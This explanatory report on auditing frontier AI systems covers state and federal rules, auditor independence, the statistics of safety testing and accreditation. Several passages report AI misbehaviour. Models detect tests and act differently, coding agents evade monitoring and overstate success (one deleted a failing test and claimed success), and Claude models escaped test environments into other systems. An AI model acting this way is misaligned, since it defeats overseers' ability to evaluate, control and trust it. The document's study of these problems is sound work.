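The threshold will probably miss more models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, when the audits start, and fall well below the threshold.

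Computing power is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and two accountants given the same records should get similar answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines frontier systems by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This would include an efficient model, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is, and companies would have a reason to make their models look worse on the tests used. Legislators could combine the two measures by using the 10²⁶ threshold to determine which companies need an auditor, and requiring the audit to cover every model that performs at least as well as the company's weakest model above the threshold. This would still miss a company that never crosses the threshold, so the state would also need the power to designate developers based on test results.

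### The White House accord

At the federal level, developers have made promises but have no duty to hire auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

According to Mascellino, the accord has four layers. Companies set up internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports. The second and third layers correspond roughly to internal and external audit, but none of the four includes a duty to record decisions or a body to check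 the auditors.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Voluntary |
| Start | 2028 | Auditor hired by the end of 2026 |
| Question for the auditor | Has the developer met the act's requirements and followed its framework? | Are the developer's controls working? |
| Independence | No financial interests, no fees that depend on results | Required but not defined |
| Who receives the report | The board can read it in full; the state and the public get redacted copies | The board committee |
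| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None announced |

The accord's question is in one way better, because controls can fail even when a company follows its framework to the letter. But Desai points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter requirements, but her point is hard to dispute. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader objection that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

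In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

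The deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will presumably use. The board committees could meet before anyone has had time to find out whether the standards work. The auditor's job has also become less clear. The September accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls work, but in a December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House asks companies to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a model every day is operating one of the controls, so it should not also audit that control.

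Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Breaking a promise could still hurt a company's reputation. Reporters can ask each of the six companies in January who its auditor is, and a company that can't answer will look bad beside five that can. That pressure works well for getting companies to hire an auditor but poorly for influencing the scope of the audit, which outsiders may never see.

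According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, Duball reports, Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological change has made an earlier House task force's legislative ideas obsolete.

The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent. A voluntary accord that doesn't define independence would be unlikely to qualify. Congress could still override the act, and members of Congress have already tried to pre-empt state AI laws.

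### Who should pay the auditor

Illinois and the White House let the company choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The main argument for this is speed. Private firms can hire specialists at market salaries and expand as demand grows, whereas a government agency may take years to get a budget and then lose its best people to the companies it inspects. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that using private auditors, commercial and non-profit, would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and agility. It adds that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Having companies pay also spares taxpayers the expense.

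A developer can replace an auditor who reports something unwelcome, but not a government inspector. A law can also let inspectors arrive unannounced, demand documents, see classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and order a company to act on what they find. An auditor who discovers that a model could help build a pathogen can only report it and rely on the board to act. For risks that would fall mostly on people other than the company's customers, this seems a strong argument for at least some public inspection.

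But government inspectors answer to politicians, who may not want them to inspect. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and an agency under a president with that view might do very little. Government criteria can also change with the administration, as when the White House instructed NIST to drop certain subjects from its risk framework. A private auditor with a five-year contract might be more willing to report bad news than an official a minister can dismiss.

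Each side is mostly right about the other's weakness, so several proposals keep private auditors but reduce the company's influence over them. The mildest is the rule in Illinois that fees cannot depend on results. This rule doesn't remove the auditor's largest incentive, which is to keep the client. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for five years. After the first year's fee, another $8 million depends on the client's goodwill, even if the first contract doesn't mention it. A fixed term of several years that the client cannot cancel would help until the last year, when the auditor starts hoping for a renewal. A ban on renewal would solve that problem but force a new team to learn the company's systems every few years.

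Under a stronger proposal, a regulator would choose the auditor instead of the company. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would use it to pay the auditors it assigns. Researchers arranged much the same system for factories in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Auditors would then compete for the regulator's approval, so the method depends on the regulator wanting accurate reports. Illinois's act already charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering the law, and legislators could extend that charge to cover the auditors' fees.

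Insurers could also pay for the audit, or at least require one before they offer cover. An insurer loses money if the auditor misses a problem, so it wants an accurate audit more than the developer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. However, an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so an insurer that would pay out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from one that kills a million people. Insurance is therefore better suited to the bank's fraud model than to catastrophic risk.

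*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, whoever pays for the audit, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. These would be hard to introduce quickly because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have recently worked for a developer, and a two-year wait would exclude them just as the first audits begin. A more practical rule for the first few years would let them join an audit team immediately but bar them from auditing their former employer or anything they helped to build.

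## What testing can show an auditor, and for how long

Even with a good contract, an auditor has to work out what the evidence supports. Suppose the bank launches a chatbot that answers questions about customers' accounts, and claims the chatbot reveals one customer's details to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The board might ask an auditor whether staff followed the release procedure, whether the chatbot behaves as claimed, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

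The auditor can check whether the procedure was followed by reading the release record and its timestamp, and by asking the person who signed it what they looked at. Running the chatbot wouldn't show this, because a chatbot released without a security review may still behave well. The auditor has to test the chatbot or observe it in use to find out how it behaves.

Testing can't show whether the risk is acceptable. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 disclosures a month. Whether customers should accept that depends on what the chatbot reveals, how often human staff make the same mistake, and who is entitled to decide on the customers' behalf. The auditor can supply the figure of 100 and report whether the board approved it, but the board or a regulator, not the auditor, should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

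### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the auditor runs n test conversations and the chatbot reveals nothing. If its true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

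p ≈ 3/n

The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 clean conversations to support a claim that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 29,956. The table shows that smaller tests reveal little about rare failures.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a system failing 1 in 1,000 times passes | Chance that a system failing 1 in 10,000 times passes |
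|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% | 98% |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | Under 0.1% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Under 0.1% | 5% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Tests of this size are useful for common failures, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100. They provide almost no evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini, who pointed out in 1993 that demonstrating very small failure rates takes very many trials.

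A single failure makes the claim much harder to support. One disclosure in 30,000 conversations raises the upper bound on the disclosure rate to about 1 in 6,300, and the auditor would need about 47,000 conversations in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. If the bank fixes the fault, the auditor can't reuse the other 29,999 results, because the repaired chatbot is a different system.

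Computers can run many trials when a program can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used million-sample evaluations on school mathematics problems. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate was about 5 in a million, at a stricter confidence level than 95%. Marking a chatbot's conversations is harder because someone has to define what counts as revealing a customer's details. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. If the auditor's software catches only half of the chatbot's disclosures, the bound doubles to 6/n, and 30,000 conversations with no detected disclosures support only an upper bound of 1 in 5,000.

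The number of trials needed also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose two regulators think a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The first considers an unsafe release ten times as bad as a needless delay, and the second considers it 100 times as bad. By Kaur's method, the first needs 4,602 clean trials and the second needs 9,204. After 5,000 clean trials, they would disagree about releasing the system even though they agreed on what the test had shown.

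### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The difference from real queries is partly deliberate, because the tests are meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without reason to think that test inputs resemble real ones, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

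Average failure rates are especially misleading when people attack the system. If one phrasing in a million makes the chatbot reveal account details, an auditor who tests 30,000 random conversations will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it in every conversation.

Auditors therefore hire experts to attack the system (red-teaming), but they have to count the results differently. An expert who tries 100 approaches, adjusting each based on the last, has run only one trial, though that trial can still be very informative. Suppose a red team can break into 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break into the chatbot, the odds that the chatbot is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An auditor using random prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much. However, the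 auditor can only know the 90% figure by testing the team on systems with known flaws, and Kaur says that AI companies almost never publish results of this kind.

Even ordinary test prompts are rarely independent, because developers often write a few scripts and generate many variants of each. A chatbot that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. A standard correction estimates how many independent trials the test is worth:

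effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of variants per script and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the auditor's 30,000 conversations come from 1,200 scripts with 25 variants each, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 8,800 independent conversations. The claim they support weakens from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, but ignoring the correlation always makes a clean test look better than it is.

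Published results often leave out the figures needed for this correction. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

### How an accurate result can mislead

The version an auditor tests is sometimes not the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one cause "configuration drift". The same model can behave differently after a developer changes its instructions, its filters, the tools it can use or the rules that decide which model answers which customer. Auditors can check whether the tested and live models match by comparing statistical patterns in their outputs, but this requires more access than most auditors now get.

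A developer can also tune a system to the test. If the bank knows which 500 questions the auditor will ask, it can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. A model can come across test answers by accident too, if it searches the web during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that such answers reach the public web through research papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. Auditors can reduce the problem by using private questions, rewording old ones, and running the test in a secure environment where the company can't watch it.

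Models that recognise tests are harder to deal with. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

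The study measured only whether models could tell the difference when asked, so it does not show whether they notice without prompting or act on what they notice. It also assumed that the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved their scores in opposite directions. A model can therefore fail a safety test because it misunderstands what is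 being tested.

In a small experiment, a newer model took a shortcut much less often when told it was being tested, which worries auditors more than the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. Adding a sentence that said the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

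Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know whether to trust the model more or less. An auditor with the same problem should report how easily the model can detect the test, and may have to refuse to give a conclusion. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

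OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that uses recent conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how an unreleased model would respond. This deals with both unrealistic inputs and the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. But an outside auditor would depend on the company to provide a complete set of conversations.

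### What each kind of access adds

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | That the system can fail in a particular way, or that it resisted the attacks tried | Failures that need more skilful probing; whether customers use the same version |
| Model internals | Whether the model distinguishes tests from real use; how it behaves without safeguards | Who approved the release; what other systems the company runs |
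| Staff and records | Whether staff followed the procedure; whether they left out bad results | How the system behaves; anything that nobody recorded or mentions |

When an auditor can only query a system, finding a problem is much stronger evidence than finding none. If the auditor gets the chatbot to reveal a customer's address and can do it again, the bank can't dispute that the chatbot is capable of it. Finding no such case might only mean that the auditor lacked skill or time.

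Access to internals lets the auditor check some things that the model's answers don't show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of each of six models, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. An auditor who could do this reliably could partly overcome a model's ability to detect tests. But a signal inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model acts on it, and outsiders seldom get access to the internals of the leading commercial models.

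An auditor can use records and staff to explain results that neither queries nor internals can explain. If the auditor's queries uncover one disclosure, a change log might show that an engineer connected the chatbot to a second customer database in March. The auditor would then know which other conversations to examine. Verma and colleagues point out that poor logs limit this kind of tracing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need access to people above all. Staff can point them to the documents that matter.

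Audits with deeper access cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at its lowest assurance level, which relies mainly on queries, and $1 million or more at the next level, which adds some access to internals, many more records and wider interviews.

### When a conclusion expires

A conclusion about how an AI system behaves holds only while the system and its use stay close to what the auditor tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that such a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A correct finding that staff followed the release procedure on 19 October, by contrast, remains true after the system changes.

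| What changes | Example at the bank | What the auditor has to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier replaces it, or the bank trains it further | Nearly every test of behaviour |
| The surrounding software | An engineer loosens a filter or connects another database | Every test that relied on the old filter or data |
| The use | The bank opens the chatbot to businesses whose staff share accounts | Whether the test conversations still resemble real ones |

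Changes in how people use AI are the easiest to miss because they can happen without a new release. OpenAI warns that use has changed so much in the past few years that older public conversations may not reveal the failures that occur in current ones.

External auditors can combine periodic and event-triggered reviews, as internal auditors do. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes reviews triggered by new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of settings that can change at any time. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filters, and would lapse or carry less weight if one of them changed materially.

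Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. If every reworded instruction triggered a test of 30,000 conversations, the bank's engineers would soon stop reporting small changes. A workable rule might require 3,000 conversations after a minor change, enough to support a bound of 1 in 1,000, and the full test after a new model, a new data source or a new group of users.

Monitoring real use supplies far more evidence than testing. A chatbot with a million conversations a month has more than 30,000 a day. But every failure found this way has already affected someone, and monitoring works only if a person or program recognises the failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2%, and severe cases of overstating success in a similar share. In one session,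 the agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. A failure that occurs in 2% of sessions would probably appear in a sample of 150, but a reviewer who read only the agents' summaries could miss every case, even after reviewing all 8,600 sessions.

### Whether auditors can keep up

Krywko reports a common criticism that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for auditing them. The criticism is strongest where models may recognise that they are being tested. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapted their behaviour to the person they appeared to be talking to, and were more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce,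 says this is no longer visible in newer ones. He told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Steinhardt replies that random samples of real use don't let auditors anticipate new problems. For the bank, sampling could show that the chatbot reveals more in real use than in tests, but only tests can catch a fault before the chatbot reaches customers. An auditor needs both, and should be suspicious when the two give different results.

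*Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that auditing could fall behind the industry. It recommends automating audit procedures where possible and letting auditors change their scope as problems emerge. In January 2026 it suggested that continuous oversight with full access to a company's models might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon. Such oversight would make out-of-date conclusions less common, but it would help less when models can recognise a test, because running that test more often doesn't make its results more trustworthy. Procedure is easier to audit, because checking whether someone signed off on a release works much as it did before AI.

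Auditors could also keep up by working inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators there, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Embedded evaluators could learn of a change on the day it happened. But Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff over Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". As a partial safeguard, the embedded evaluators could gather the evidence while colleagues who have never worked at the company draw the conclusions.

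## Accreditation and certification: who checks the auditors

A bank that hires an outside auditor for its chatbot can't easily tell whether the auditor is any good, just as its customers can't tell whether the chatbot is safe. Two firms might each offer 30,000 test conversations, one at half the price because its software misses half of the disclosures. With accreditation, an authority examines the auditing firms so that the bank does not have to.

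Careful auditors have their own reason to want a credible market. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that such a market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut".

### The chain behind a certificate

The most developed example in AI is certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Four groups of people examine one another's work:

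| Who examines | Whom or what | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | An accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| The accreditation body | A certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The certification body | A company's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The company's internal auditors | The same management system | ISO/IEC 42001 and the company's own rules |

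If the bank applied for a certificate, the certification body would audit it in two stages. The auditors would first read the bank's AI policy, risk assessments and statement of applicability to see whether the system was complete enough to examine. They would then visit the bank to check whether staff followed it. If the policy required an impact assessment before each release, they would pick several releases, ask for the assessments, and interview the people who wrote them. The bank would have to correct any major failure before getting a certificate. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit would make the final decision.

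The accreditation body's assessor examines the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1. That standard applies to management systems of every kind, including quality and environmental ones, so a certification body could meet it without employing anyone who understands machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, chiefly on what the audit team must know and how much time it should spend. The assessor might open the file on an audit of a bank and ask what qualified the lead auditor to judge a fraud model, why the visit took four days rather than eight, and whether the certification body had also advised the bank. The assessor also accompanies auditors to some clients to watch them work.

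Accreditation covers specific standards, so a firm accredited for information security has to apply again for AI. Aprio, an American accounting firm, obtained accreditation for the AI standard in July 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026).

Accreditation bodies evaluate each other under a mutual recognition arrangement run by Global ACI, their international association. The only authorities above them are the governments that appoint or recognise them, so the chain of oversight ends with peers who have some interest in each other's good reputation.

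### Reading Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025 and makes the certificate available through its Trust Center. Such certificates are short, and each entry limits what a reader can conclude.

| Entry | Anthropic's case | What to make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anthropic, PBC | A business that builds a product on Claude is not covered |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Requirements for managing AI, with no limit on what a model may do |
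| Scope | Listed for commercial products | Users of consumer products should check whether it applies to them |
| Issuing body | Schellman Compliance, LLC | The firm whose auditors did the work |
| Accreditation mark | ANSI National Accreditation Board | The authority that examined Schellman |
| Expiry | About January 2028, if the usual three years apply | Valid only while Anthropic keeps passing its yearly audits |

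The scope of a certificate needs the closest reading. Anthropic lists the certification under commercial products such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and deals with the free and paid consumer versions on a separate page. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* is more specific and names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. It also describes the normal cycle, in which a certificate lasts three years with a surveillance audit each year.

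Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names Schellman as the issuer of Anthropic's certificate. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, criticised the White House accord for leaving independence undefined, and Anthropic, which signed the accord, has been her client. The accreditation mark matters because anyone can print a certificate. A careful reader would check the accreditation body's directory to confirm that Schellman is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

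The date of a registry listing can be mistaken for the date of the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry page, *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), shows Anthropic as listed since 21 October 2025, nine months after the certificate's announcement. The certificate is older than ISO/IEC 42006, so Schellman's first audit of Anthropic took place before the final rules for such audits existed. Later surveillance audits could make up for any weakness in the first.

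None of these entries names a model. Anthropic has released many models since January 2025, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and a management system certificate does not need to change with each one. The auditors ask whether the company assesses a model's risks before release, who accepts those risks, and whether staff keep the records, but they do not establish that the risks are small. A developer could correctly conclude that a model was dangerous, have an executive accept the danger in writing, and still have a working management system.

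Anthropic can therefore hold the certificate even though Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems in four cases. Those cases might reflect a weakness in how Anthropic manages testing, or they might fall outside the certificate's scope. An auditor would want to know whether the company investigated them and changed its procedures. A customer who wants to know whether Claude will get into other systems again needs test results.

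### What an accreditor can find out

An accreditor can verify an audit firm's competence, procedures and impartiality fairly well by checking qualifications, comparing audit files with the rules, and looking for clients who also buy advice from the firm. But it cannot establish that a particular audit reached the right answer, because its assessors see only a few audits and do not repeat them.

If one in ten of a firm's audits is poor, an assessor who watches two chosen at random has a 19% chance of seeing a poor one (1 − 0.9²). Reading the files from 20 audits raises the chance to 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), but only if the problem shows in the file. An auditor who accepted a false explanation from an engineer may still have produced a flawless file. Auditors also presumably take more care when an assessor is watching.

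Laboratory accreditation uses a better method, proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, sometimes knowing exactly what is in it, and compares their answers. An AI version could give ten auditing firms the same chatbot with five planted faults. A firm that found one fault while the others found four would have to explain the difference, even if its records were in order. The test would also show how often a red team breaks into a system that is known to be unsafe. The faults would have to resemble real ones and stay secret, so somebody would need to keep paying for new ones.

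*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of the number and quality of audits, and publish the results.

### California's register and its voluntary status

Governments have begun to design their own ways of checking AI auditors. The designs differ mainly in what the authority examines and whether anyone has to use them.

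| Design | What the authority examines | Compulsory? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration details and any alleged misconduct | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law | From 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors' expertise, methods and independence | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nothing yet, only a study | No | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
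| EU AI Act | The bodies that assess some high-risk systems | For those systems | From December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK roadmap | Probably the skills of individual auditors | No | In development |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | Firms that assess AI agents | No | Announced October 2026 |
| PCAOB-style overseer | Finished audits | Proposal only | None |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a purely voluntary safety test would probably not count.

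Registration requires little. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor submits contact details, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The agency publishes this information but does not require an exam. The law's rules of conduct are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Their reports must list anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. The client receives the report, but the law gives the public no right to see it.

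An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor hoping to work for the client could therefore write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit ends.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules and, largely, its reporting rules. This spares them two sets of similar duties. But those standards were written with little thought of AI models that can tell when they are being tested, so much depends on accounting firms hiring people who know about such models.

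The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees had to cover the full cost and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would be a very small expense for a large accounting firm but more than a three-person laboratory could afford.

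SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. It lets the same agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to show their qualifications and explain their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from clients. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance over false statements in an audit report. IVOs may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result.

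No developer has to hire an IVO, and designation does not mean that California endorses any AI system. The first version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to seek certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated body had certified a product that injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

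Such a presumption would have encouraged developers to look for the least demanding certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and this version might have been an example. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. That seems fairer to injured people, though it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

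Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. Under HB 797, as published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission is to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. Legislators gave the study $25,000. Some descriptions of the act, such as the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, suggest that the state is further along and on its way to licensing auditors.

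### Self-assessment in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, but for most of the uses listed in Annex III the provider carries it out alone. A company that sells a credit-scoring model to a bank would check its own quality management and technical documentation, sign a declaration, and put the CE mark on the product, so the mark is not proof of an outside inspection.

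Outside assessment comes from notified bodies, organisations that a national authority has found competent and independent. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need this assessment unless they fully apply the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the products' existing assessment, which often involves a notified body. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

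These duties begin on the same postponed dates as the act's record-keeping duties. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for meeting them, because it covers how a company manages AI in general. European standards bodies have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the act.

Self-assessment is cheap and avoids a queue for scarce assessors, but an authority may not look closely at a hiring or credit system until somebody complains. This is hard to defend for a model that decides who gets a mortgage. However, requiring a notified body to assess every such system in 2027 might have produced only hurried approvals.

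### Certifying people in Britain

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025), the British government considered accrediting firms but concluded that the technical standards were not ready. It preferred to work towards certifying or registering individual professionals, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills they need.

Some certificates for individuals already exist. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers a qualification in AI auditing to people who already hold an established auditing qualification. Certifying individuals is quicker than accrediting firms, because an examiner can test whether somebody understands sampling error without first deciding which safety test every firm should run. Auditors also keep the certificate when they change jobs.

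A well-qualified auditor can still do a bad audit if their employer allows three days for work that needs three weeks, or gets half its income from the client. Only an examination of the firm would reveal these problems. Britain's choice makes sense as a first step, but it would not be enough on its own.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Private organisations have moved faster. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

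The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 involves technical testing, which Desai says assessors repeat every quarter. If the bank's chatbot supplier had both, the accountant might confirm that only authorised engineers could connect a database, while the testers tried to make the chatbot reveal the database's contents. Each would cover something the other could miss. A quarterly test is also less likely to be out of date than an annual one.

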